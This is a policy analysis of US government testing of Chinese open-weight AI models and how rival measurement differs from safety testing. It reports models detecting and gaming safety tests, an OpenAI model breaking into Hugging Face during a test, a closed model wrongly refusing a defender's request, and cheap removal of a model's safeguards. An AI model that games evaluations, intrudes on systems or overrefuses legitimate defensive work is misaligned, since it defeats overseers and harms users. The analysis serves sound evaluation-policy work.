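The old assumption that Chinese models are safely behind American ones is weaker about safety than about the gap. The chairmen cite South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Hacking had been one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest areas in CAISI's tests. If the reports are right, DeepSeek's lag behind the leading American models did not protect the banks.

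The committees also note that GLM-5.3's safeguards were removed cheaply. Bot Mutiny reports that this cost an estimated $4,400 and lowered the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The committees made 12 recommendations, including that the government systematically evaluate Chinese models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the most sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for federal use.

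That ban would depend on the developer's nationality, so a Chinese model that passed every test would still need a waiver. That makes sense if the fear is of backdoors, which testing can't rule out, or of depending on Beijing, which testing doesn't measure. But the systematic evaluations would then mostly help private buyers and defenders, because Congress would already have decided for federal agencies.

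### Should CAISI report within 72 hours?

In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report from June, Remler (2026) makes the most specific proposal for expanding the work. The Commerce Department would publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and circulate any classified or confidential parts inside the government within 96 hours. It would announce in advance which systems it planned to test, from at least seven developers. Every assessment would include the tests for hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship that CAISI ran in 2025. Remler asks for $10 million to $20 million a year for these assessments, and for a separate classified program at the Energy Department's laboratories to test how Chinese models could help military planners or weapons designers.

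CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came 22 and 34 days after the models' releases. With UK AISI's help, it produced a limited report on Kimi K3 in a week. Remler thinks even a preliminary assessment is better than letting companies adopt a model with no independent information about it. This argument is persuasive for hijacking, because an agency can quickly run a standard set of attacks before a company connects the model to its email.

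A 72-hour deadline is riskier for capability evaluations because it leaves little time to catch a mistake like the one in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3, and an underestimate would falsely reassure defenders. Developers also don't always publish a model's weights on the day they release it. They didn't for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so CAISI would have had to test both through someone else's service or ask for early access to meet the deadline. It would be more practical to start the 72 hours when the weights come out and limit the first report to security.

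Remler also argues that the government should report what Chinese models can do in absolute terms and focus less on how far they trail American ones. A widening American lead can make officials complacent while Chinese models still become more dangerous. The South Korean attack fits this argument well. However, Remler also wants to slow Chinese developers, and without the relative figure nobody could tell whether export controls were working.

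#### From tests to restrictions

In August, Remler set out how tests would lead to action. CAISI would first publish its evaluations. NIST would then work with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary. NIST can't make such standards binding, but buyers can require suppliers to meet them. For example, NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information began as guidance and are now a condition of defense contracts. Finally, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign information technology to stop American companies from hosting models that failed.

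That last step has two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, regardless of how well the software worked. A similar ban on Moonshot would not need benchmark results. In January 2025 the department instead restricted a category of connected-car technology from China and Russia. For AI models, test results could help define such a category. Remler would accept either route, so the tests might not affect the decision, only make it easier to defend.

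Remler believes no Chinese model would come close to passing. That was a reasonable prediction for DeepSeek in 2025, but GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. Remler also writes that CAISI has found Chinese models agreeing more with the Communist Party with every release. The 2025 scores don't show this trend, because Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as the older R1-0528.

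His complaint about cloud companies is stronger. Microsoft is the only large provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, R1. It now says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", which leaves the testing to customers, most of whom are less able to do it. Remler estimates that $60 million a year would let CAISI do this testing regularly.

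### What would restrictions cost?

The House committees supplied much of the case against a broad ban on Chinese models. Companies use these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In the comparison that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. A startup that lost access to them would have to pay more or use a weaker model.

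After Kimi K3's release, officials floated measures including emergency powers and a ban in government systems. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that 179 AI companies responded with a letter against restricting open models, which OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined. It also describes how an OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to help analyze the intrusion, but its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it, so the company used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

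That is one incident, and a closed model with a program for trusted defenders might have helped just as well. But weak refusals, which count against a model in CAISI's tests, were useful to the defender here.

The article instead proposes testing all capable models, American and Chinese, for cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of human control, and taking any that fail off the market. It argues that a rule singling out Chinese open models is protectionism presented as safety. That criticism has some force where the risk comes from open weights, because a criminal can strip the safeguards from an American open model too, but less where the risk comes from Beijing's power over a developer. Neither this proposal nor a ban can control weights that people have already downloaded.

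Another option is to compete. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open models at home would hand leadership in them to other countries. Senator Cotton's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick that expresses concern about Chinese models and a desire for customers worldwide to build on American ones. Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promoting American models is easy to defend, but the goal of publicizing Chinese models' risks could put pressure on any government evaluator that found a Chinese model to be safe.

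### Is CAISI impartial?

CAISI's mandate gives it a conflict of interest. The U.S. Department of Commerce tells it to evaluate adversaries' systems, and also to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The danger is smaller with CAISI because it has no power to regulate, but foreign buyers still have reason to check its work.

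Commerce Secretary Lutnick has made it harder to see the evaluator as impartial. He announced in 2025 that American AI "dominates" DeepSeek, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) quotes him as concluding that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That doesn't follow from a gap in performance. Being worse at repairing software doesn't make a model dangerous, and CAISI hadn't tested foreign models in general. The hijacking result would have supported his conclusion much better.

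In July 2026, Lutnick announced that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", according to a social media post on Damus (2026). CAISI and UK AISI had tested only hacking and had called their work preliminary. Six days before they published it, David Sacks, a White House adviser, had used Kimi K3 for the opposite purpose. It had just taken first place on a ranking of web programming, and Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race, in support of lighter regulation, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. (Chow's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model.)

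A large gap therefore suits Lutnick, a small one suits Sacks, and the House chairmen's case depends on Chinese models being dangerous. Because these officials benefit from different results, it isn't obvious which way political pressure would push the scores.

#### How CAISI's own language changed

The reports are more careful than the politicians, and they have become more so. The table compares how CAISI presented four of its evaluations.

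| Evaluation | How CAISI presented it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | "Shortcomings and Risks" in the headline; behind in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | The most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | "Probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release; "mixed" on safeguards and security |
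| Kimi K3, July 2026 | "Preliminary" in the title; behind the leading American models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

In 2025, NIST opened its press release with four ways in which DeepSeek lagged, while CAISI began its assessment of GLM-5.2 with the model's strengths. The comparison is a little unfair, because people write press releases to attract attention, and CAISI also admitted in 2025 that its methods had limitations. But the change goes beyond tone, since CAISI's test of V4 Pro also reversed its 2025 finding on cost.

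#### What would show bias?

Independent private benchmarks also show a larger gap, which suggests that CAISI's finding doesn't come from biased test selection. CAISI's political questions are more one-sided, because they are designed so that only a model that favors Beijing can score badly.

Timing can distort a comparison even when every score is correct. CAISI published its results for R1 in September 2025 and compared the model with GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. A report in February would have compared R1 with weaker American models, so the delay partly explains R1's large deficit. The headline comparison, between V3.1 and GPT-5, was fair because both models came out in the same month.

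Selective publication would be worse, and outsiders can't rule it out. If officials withheld reports in which Chinese models did well, the published reports could each be accurate but misleading as a set. The GLM-5.3 assessment is some evidence against this, since it credited a Chinese model with a record and came out after the reported order to stop publishing. But an alarming result helps anyone who wants restrictions. Remler's proposal to announce in advance which models CAISI will test would help, because a missing report would be obvious.

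Since outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests, results from foreign institutes are a partial substitute:

- On GLM-5.2, UK AISI found the same cyber lag as CAISI on short tasks and a longer one on its simulated network.
- On GLM-5.3, Japan's ExploitBench score works out to about 52%, against CAISI's 61%.
- On political content, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Remler.

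CAISI's cyber estimates for Chinese models are equal to or higher than other testers', though the Japanese figure comes from a different setup. If CAISI were biasing its cyber results in favor of American models, those estimates should be lower. In general capability, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is at the long end of the published range. A simpler explanation than bias is that CAISI's general estimate relies on harder, more private tests, while its cyber estimate gives more weight to short tasks, at which Chinese models do best. A cynic could still point out that a security agency benefits from finding both that America is ahead and that China is still dangerous.

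These checks have limits. Japan and Britain are American allies, and their institutes both used ExploitBench. UK AISI produced the Kimi K3 assessment jointly with CAISI, so it can't count as independent confirmation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* correctly reports the two institutes' findings as a single result. None of the three governments has checked CAISI's cost comparison or its eight-month estimate. An institute in a country that buys from both the United States and China would be a more impartial evaluator.

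### How has China responded?

The best-known Chinese replies address accusations of copying, not CAISI's scores. The Chinese embassy called the White House's distillation accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Moonshot denied distilling other models to build Kimi K3 and credited its own innovations. In its own research, DeepSeek had conceded CAISI's point about jailbreaks.

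Beijing has also taken measures like those it objects to. Chinese authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor them, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*. China already screens AI models before public launch and has approved no American ones. That weakens any Chinese complaint about protectionism, though it doesn't make an American ban wise.

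Chinese institutes test American models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, included several in risk tests published in July 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ranks American and Chinese models side by side. The nearest official counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the Chinese government backs the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and expects the association's safety work to compete with the government's wish for economic growth.

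In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" for AI in a speech that also encouraged open source. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), China would need to measure dangerous capabilities reliably to pursue both goals. Measuring American models is harder still. A Chinese tester can download gpt-oss, but the strongest American models are closed and their developers officially refuse Chinese users, so the tester must use overseas proxies, much as the companies accused of distillation did.

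## Does measuring a rival differ in kind from safety testing?

CAISI gives hacking tasks to unreleased American models to find dangers before release, and to Chinese models partly to find out who is ahead. A Chinese tester who reached GPT-5.5 through a proxy could give it the same tasks and would probably get similar scores. If safety testing and measuring a rival are the same activity, one office can do both, and a report that a Chinese model is far behind should also reassure a hospital that fears hackers. But the hospital could still be in danger if the two activities differ, even if every score in the report is correct.

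### The case that they are the same

The same people measure rival models and do safety testing. On its careers page, CAISSI, as the center now calls itself, describes a Frontier Assessment team that assesses American and foreign systems and works with American labs on tests before release. Its other testing teams specialize in subjects such as cyber, chemistry and biology, or agent security, and none specializes in China. The AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies, to test AI for national security risks. After the institute was renamed CAISI, it kept the taskforce and expanded it to more than ten agencies.

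The methods are largely the same too. CAISI tests American and Chinese agents with the same software, and its draft guidance on benchmarking, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draws partly on its experience testing American models.

Even the official purposes of safety testing and measuring rivals overlap. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The stated aims were to improve products and to help the government understand AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". Measuring the American lead over China requires measuring American models, so a safety test of an unreleased American model also supplies half of that comparison. Chris Fall, then the center's director, called the work "independent, rigorous measurement science" and did not suggest that the science differed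 for rival models.

On this view, a score is a fact about a model and the conditions of the test, and it is the same whoever reads it. How officials later use CAISI's scores is a political matter and doesn't change what CAISI did.

### The case that they are different

But testers have to make many choices before they get a score, and they can't make them sensibly without knowing what the score is for. Governments that test AI agree. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to first decide why they are testing, because the purpose affects everything from the choice of benchmark to the scoring. It gives two examples of a purpose: comparing the capabilities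 of different models, and assessing the risk that people will misuse a model for cyberattacks.

The guidance recommends average accuracy for describing typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks on any attempt, while model B always solves the same 40 tasks and never solves the others. On average, B is better, by 40% to 30%. If each model gets five attempts at every task and one success is enough, B still solves 40 tasks, but A should solve about 83, because

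1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Model B should rank first as a reliable assistant, but model A is the greater concern if an attacker is patient. Both assessments can use the same transcripts but need different summaries.

Congress may also write the distinction into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the June text of Obernolte's bill, gives the center separate duties to test models for security risks under voluntary agreements and to compare American and adversary capabilities. Companies in adversary countries can't sign those agreements. A third duty, to evaluate both American and adversary systems, overlaps with the other two, so the bill better supports treating safety testing and measuring rivals as separate jobs than assigning them to separate offices.

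### Six differences in practice

The table shows how the two usually differ.

| | Safety testing | Rival measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this model cause serious harm? | Which country is ahead, and by how much? |
| Access | The developer's cooperation | Downloaded weights, or none |
| Who can act on the result | Mainly the developer | Officials, defenders and buyers |
| Developer's incentive | To look harmless | To look strong to customers |
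| Publication | Often delayed until a repair | At officials' discretion |
| Most harmful error | Missing a danger | Misjudging the lead in either direction |

In the June 2026 executive order, the White House told agencies to set a threshold of cyber ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that passes this threshold stays above it whatever other companies release. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, would have widened if OpenAI had released a stronger model the next day, even though V4 Pro would have been as dangerous as before.

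By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with American developers, some on unreleased models. The developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had to wait for Z.ai to publish the weights. This difference in access is a weak argument that measuring a rival differs in kind from safety testing, because anyone can also download OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a Chinese company could in principle offer early access.

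When safety testers find flaws in a company's product, the company can act on them. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and kept testing it after release. According to OpenAI, the testers found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless, then found a way around those protections. Because OpenAI runs the service, it can repair such flaws for everyone. CAISI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both improved their security because of its work.

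Publishing a rival's flaws also helps the rival. Z.ai can use CAISI's public report on GLM-5.2 to fix the weaknesses in its next model, although it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

A safety test doesn't guarantee action either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no company or federal official has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI's results apparently had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though CAISI seems to have tested the model concerned a few days before it went offline.

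Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on long coding tasks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. Z.ai published no benchmark results for cyber ability, agent hijacking or safeguards. That fits a company that wants to look strong to its customers and has little to gain from looking dangerous. American companies have similar incentives, so a tester should distrust low self-reported scores for dangerous abilities and high ones for useful abilities from companies in either country.

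The model's own behavior can also distort a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that in a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never detecting that they were being tested to detecting it nearly as often as American models. V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that one scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Detection affects a capability comparison only if it changes how hard the model tries.

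Safety testing can require secrecy: publishing the ChatGPT Agent flaws before OpenAI had repaired them would have helped attackers. Rival measurement may require it too, since a developer can train its next model on a published test. Under the House bill, the center would have to keep a company's information confidential unless the company agreed to its release, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The center's director could choose whether to publish its own evaluations of American and Chinese systems.

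Safety testers have reason to lean toward caution, because a false alarm may lose a company some weeks of sales, while a missed danger may do people much more harm. It is less obvious which way to err when measuring a rival. Overestimating Soviet missiles helped to justify a larger American arsenal, but underestimating them could have left the country unprepared.

The differences in the question being answered and in the kind of error seem deeper than the others. CAISI could sign an agreement with Z.ai and get early access, private discussions and repairs, but testing a model against a danger threshold would still not show who was ahead.

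### Why weak elicitation has different effects

Suppose applicants to a fire brigade run two kilometers into a headwind. If they are racing for one job, the wind hardly matters as long as it slows them all equally. But if everyone who finishes within ten minutes gets a job, the wind makes fit applicants fail.

Weak elicitation works like the headwind. Call the difference between what a model can do and what testers get out of it the shortfall. Then

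measured ability = true ability − shortfall,

and

measured lead = true lead + rival's shortfall − home side's shortfall.

A safety test works only if the shortfall is close to zero, while a comparison works as long as the two models' shortfalls are equal. The table illustrates this with an American model whose true ability is 1200 and a Chinese one whose true ability is 1000, assuming models become dangerous at 950. The numbers are invented, but the scale is like the one CAISI uses.

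| Elicitation | American score | Chinese score | Measured lead | Does the Chinese model look dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full for both | 1200 | 1000 | 200 | Yes |
| 100 points short for both | 1100 | 900 | 200 | No |
| 100 points short for the Chinese model only | 1200 | 900 | 300 | No |
| 100 points short for the American model only | 1100 | 1000 | 100 | Yes |

In the second row, the comparison is accurate but the safety finding is wrong. The third row is worse, because the tester misses a danger and also overstates the American lead. If the top American score rises by 40 points a month, the lead appears to be seven and a half months when it is five. Officials who wanted to hear that the country was well ahead would have little reason to look for the mistake.

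#### What CAISI switched off

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the American models without their outer safeguards in the capability tests, but turned the safeguards back on for the hijacking and refusal tests so that the models matched what the public gets. It tested GLM-5.2 without outer safeguards throughout.

Both choices suit their purposes. If a filter had blocked GPT-5.5 halfway through a hacking task, the American lead would have looked smaller than it was.

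However, the capability tests do not compare the models' danger on equal terms. CAISI tested the American models in a more dangerous form than the public can use, but it did not train away GLM-5.2's refusals, as an attacker could. CAISI therefore presents its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference to the exploit-writing results, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. It could matter much more for biology, where GLM-5.2 does refuse some questions.

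#### How hard did the testers try?

CAISI tried to get good results from GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks to check that its copy was working properly. The check was worthwhile because testers who run a model on their own machines can weaken it by accident, as the International Network warns.

CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with instructions from Z.ai, which ask the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without them, the scores were 5–10% lower. On OTIS-AIME 2025, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, just above Opus 4.8's 97.1%. Without the instructions, it would have scored between about 89% and 94%, behind Opus 4.8. A few lines about how to present an answer could therefore change which model ranked higher, though with only 30 problems, neither ranking means much.

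UK AISI did less, and acknowledges that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do. When V4 Pro refused some of the short hacking tasks, mostly ones about working out how a finished program functions, UK AISI tried again a few times and the model complied.

The effect on UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is unclear. If the closed models also got no special effort, the lag could be about right even though every model can do more than its score suggests. If UK AISI had more practice at getting good work out of the closed models, the true lag is shorter and defenders have less time. "Slightly" is also a guess about the effect of work the testers didn't do. Before Japan's institute corrected its settings, its test put GLM-5.3 far behind Opus 4.8 instead of ahead of it. That result would have hidden a danger and shown an American lead that didn't exist.

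The obvious remedy is to get the best performance from every model. The International Network recommends the same scoring rules for everyone, but allows different prompts and settings when testers want to know the most each model can do. To avoid misleading themselves, testers should try out those settings on one part of the benchmark, typically 70–80% of the tasks, and report results from the rest.

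This is good advice for a large benchmark. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so by that rule the testers would report results on 8 to 12 of them. That might be enough to discover that a model can take control of a browser component, since a single clear success proves it, but it is far too few to show that one model is two months ahead of another. On a small benchmark, testers may have to choose between searching hard for a danger and measuring a gap precisely.

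### Sorting the GLM-5.2 report

One can sort the four parts of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 by whether each result would matter as much if Z.ai were an American company.

| Part | Question it mainly answers | As important if Z.ai were American? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Who is ahead? | No |
| Cyber capability | Who is ahead, and what could an attacker do? | The danger, yes; the lag, no |
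| Agent security | Is the model safe to use? | Yes |
| Safeguards | How easily can people misuse it? | Yes |

The overall result, that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, serves almost entirely to measure a rival. If Z.ai were in California, buyers would still want to know the result, but few people in Congress would care that one American company was six months behind another. The result also doesn't help anyone decide what to repair. For example, a hospital can't use GLM-5.2's score in competition mathematics to decide which computers to patch.

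The part on agent security passes the test easily. A company that lets an agent read its email needs to know whether strangers can hijack the agent, and a hijacked agent does the same damage whichever country its developer is in. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on agent security too, but mainly in a way that helps a buyer choose between products.

Weak safeguards also expose people to the same harm whether a model is American or Chinese. Remler writes in Just Security that a DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds that can take a victim's savings.

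CAISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 measure both its lag behind American models and its usefulness to criminals. CAISI found the model about as good as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The exploit tests also show what a criminal could get from a model that anyone can download, and an American open-weight model with the same score would help the same criminals. Only the response would differ, because American officials could have asked an American developer to delay the release.

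CAISI was less clear about how dangerous GLM-5.2 was than about how far it lagged. It reported that the model reached 21% of ExploitBench's milestones but didn't say what percentage should cause alarm. Two weeks later, CAISI and UK AISI were clearer about the danger of Kimi K3. They reported that it trailed the leading American models and that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Someone responsible for such a network can use the second finding without knowing the first.

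The test is limited because the risk of a deliberate backdoor, or of political influence from Beijing, depends on who made the model but not on who is ahead. IFP lists this risk separately from the size of the American lead and the level of ability at which open-weight models become unacceptable biological risks. Checking for backdoors is closer to vetting a supplier than to measuring a rival or safety testing. The GLM-5.2 report's four parts are easy to sort because none of them covers backdoors or political content. The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek would have been harder to sort because it included questions about Communist Party narratives.

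### How open weights blur the line

Unlike Soviet missiles, the Chinese models that Washington measures as a rival's technology are also products that Americans use at work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of this use was hard to track.

The chairmen's joint report compares the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The comparison is a good warning about dependence, but it exaggerates how hard it would be for most companies to switch, since replacing a downloaded model is often much easier than replacing the equipment on a thousand radio masts.

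If American companies are already running GLM-5.2, testing it for hijacking is ordinary product safety, like crash-testing an imported car. Buyers can act on the result, even though the government can't make Z.ai change anything. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI will support testing when federal agencies buy AI, so government purchasing is another reason to test a model, unrelated to any race.

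The lag between closed and open-weight models can also be safety information. UK AISI measures it to estimate how long defenders have to prepare, not to find out who is ahead. The lag would matter just as much for that purpose if all the developers were American.

When an American developer publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies can download them, build on them and use them for military work. A safety test of an American open-weight model is therefore also an estimate of the capabilities China is about to receive.

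If more Chinese developers withheld their weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, measuring a rival and safety testing would separate again to some extent. Testing each new release for safety would be less urgent, but officials would want to know how good the models were just as much.

### Is it a difference in kind?

Few people have argued explicitly about whether measuring a rival differs in kind from safety testing, but their proposals imply answers. The Just Security article that opposed a ban on Chinese models called for the same tests, with the same consequences, for every capable model. This is the clearest version of the view that the two are the same activity.

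Remler wants Chinese models judged in absolute terms, which is close to safety testing for those models. He adds that focusing on the gap between American and Chinese models can breed defeatism when the American lead shrinks. But he still supports the race, and wants the government to "degrade China's AI developers". He also asks for a report on China's AI industry twice a year, separate from the risk assessments of new models, which serve a different purpose.

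One evaluator can serve more than one audience. UK AISI has two aims, even when it works with American companies. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says it wants to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

As measurement, assessing a rival's model differs from safety testing in degree rather than in kind, though the difference is large in practice. If testers could get the most out of every model, the shortfalls in the earlier table would all be zero, and the same results could be used to look for danger and to measure the lead. The two activities differ because time, tasks and staff are limited, and testers have to decide which errors to tolerate.

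Measuring a rival and testing for safety differ in kind as judgements, because neither answer follows from the other. A model can be well behind and still dangerous, as DeepSeek's seems to have been when an attacker used it against South Korean banks. The best models of ten years ago led the world but couldn't have helped anyone attack a bank. An analyst who knows that China is eight months behind still has to test whether its models have passed a dangerous threshold. Finding that they have wouldn't show whether the United States has a large enough lead to pause. More accurate measurement of either the lead or the danger wouldn't remove the need to measure the other.

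This doesn't mean the government needs two testing offices. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth may conflict with safety. Moving CAISI might ease that conflict, but splitting it would create two small teams that need the same specialists and the same scores for American models.

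The one good argument for some separation is that American developers let CAISI test their unreleased models voluntarily, and they may become reluctant if they think the results will support export controls on their own products or a politician's claim about the race. The House bill's confidentiality rule would do more to reassure them than a second office would, because companies care more about what happens to their information than about who collects it.

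CAISI could answer the two questions separately with the same staff. To measure the lead, it would publish results with comparable settings and a realistic margin of error. To measure the danger, it would pick a few abilities, decide in advance what result would be alarming, and try to draw out those abilities as hard as a determined attacker would, which for an open-weight model includes removing its refusals. At UK AISI's prices, ten more full-length runs of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network would cost only about $460, so most of the added expense would be the testers' time.

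## Does knowing the size of the lead make a race safer?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use part of its lead to make AI safe. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower improvement of AI models. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment work.

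*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that is right, officials need to know the lead to know how much time they have. If they underestimate it, they will rush unnecessarily, as American leaders did over the missile gap.

A country that knows it is ahead may still not slow down. American and British scientists worked on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, investigators following the Allied armies had found papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested a bomb the next July. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan. A country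 ahead in AI could likewise use its lead to win customers or build weapons instead of making its systems safer.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

There is also a more surprising objection, which is that knowing the lead can itself make the rivals take more risks. It comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

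- Each team has a capability c. Every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions cost a team speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety makes no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

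When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners on safety helps little. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for itself, given the others' choices, and the result depends on what the teams know. In one example, two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1.

Suppose that neither team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, but its AI is also more dangerous if it wins. With n teams, the two effects balance at

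s = µ / (e × n),

or at 1 if that is lower. Here the formula gives 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, so both teams are completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has less reason to be careful, because lower safety hurts it only if it wins, which it seldom does. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c / (en − e + 1), which here is half its capability.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap between them. The trailing team can win only by giving up enough safety to close the gap, so the leader lowers its own safety until its rival no longer finds overtaking worth the risk. The leader's safety is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

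The table gives the chance of disaster for two example pairs and for the average of all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

On average, each step toward more knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information that can do harm.

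The safest case requires developers not to know how capable their own models are, so CAISI could not bring it about by withholding its results. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 still don't know how hard superintelligence is, but they test their own models thoroughly, so the effect of publishing a rival's capability is closer to the step from 33% to 42%.

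That step combines two opposite effects. In half of all pairs, the trailing team has less than half the leader's capability. For those pairs, the formulas give an average risk of 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 17% when both know the gap. In the other half, where the teams are closer, knowing the gap raises the average risk from 33% to 67%. Disclosure is worse on average only because it adds more risk in close races than it removes in uneven ones.

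Making both teams' capabilities public can even lower the average risk. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, where cutting corners gains a team more but the teams are less hostile, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public.

### When does disclosure help?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the same three information conditions to states racing for a dangerous military technology. Its main point about information is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have reason to compete harder when they discover they are close. The overall effect depends on which discovery is more likely, whereas Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger.

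The two models also differ in how a lead affects who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest-scoring team always wins, however small its margin. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a lead raises the probability of winning, and how much a small lead helps varies from race to race. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead helps more.

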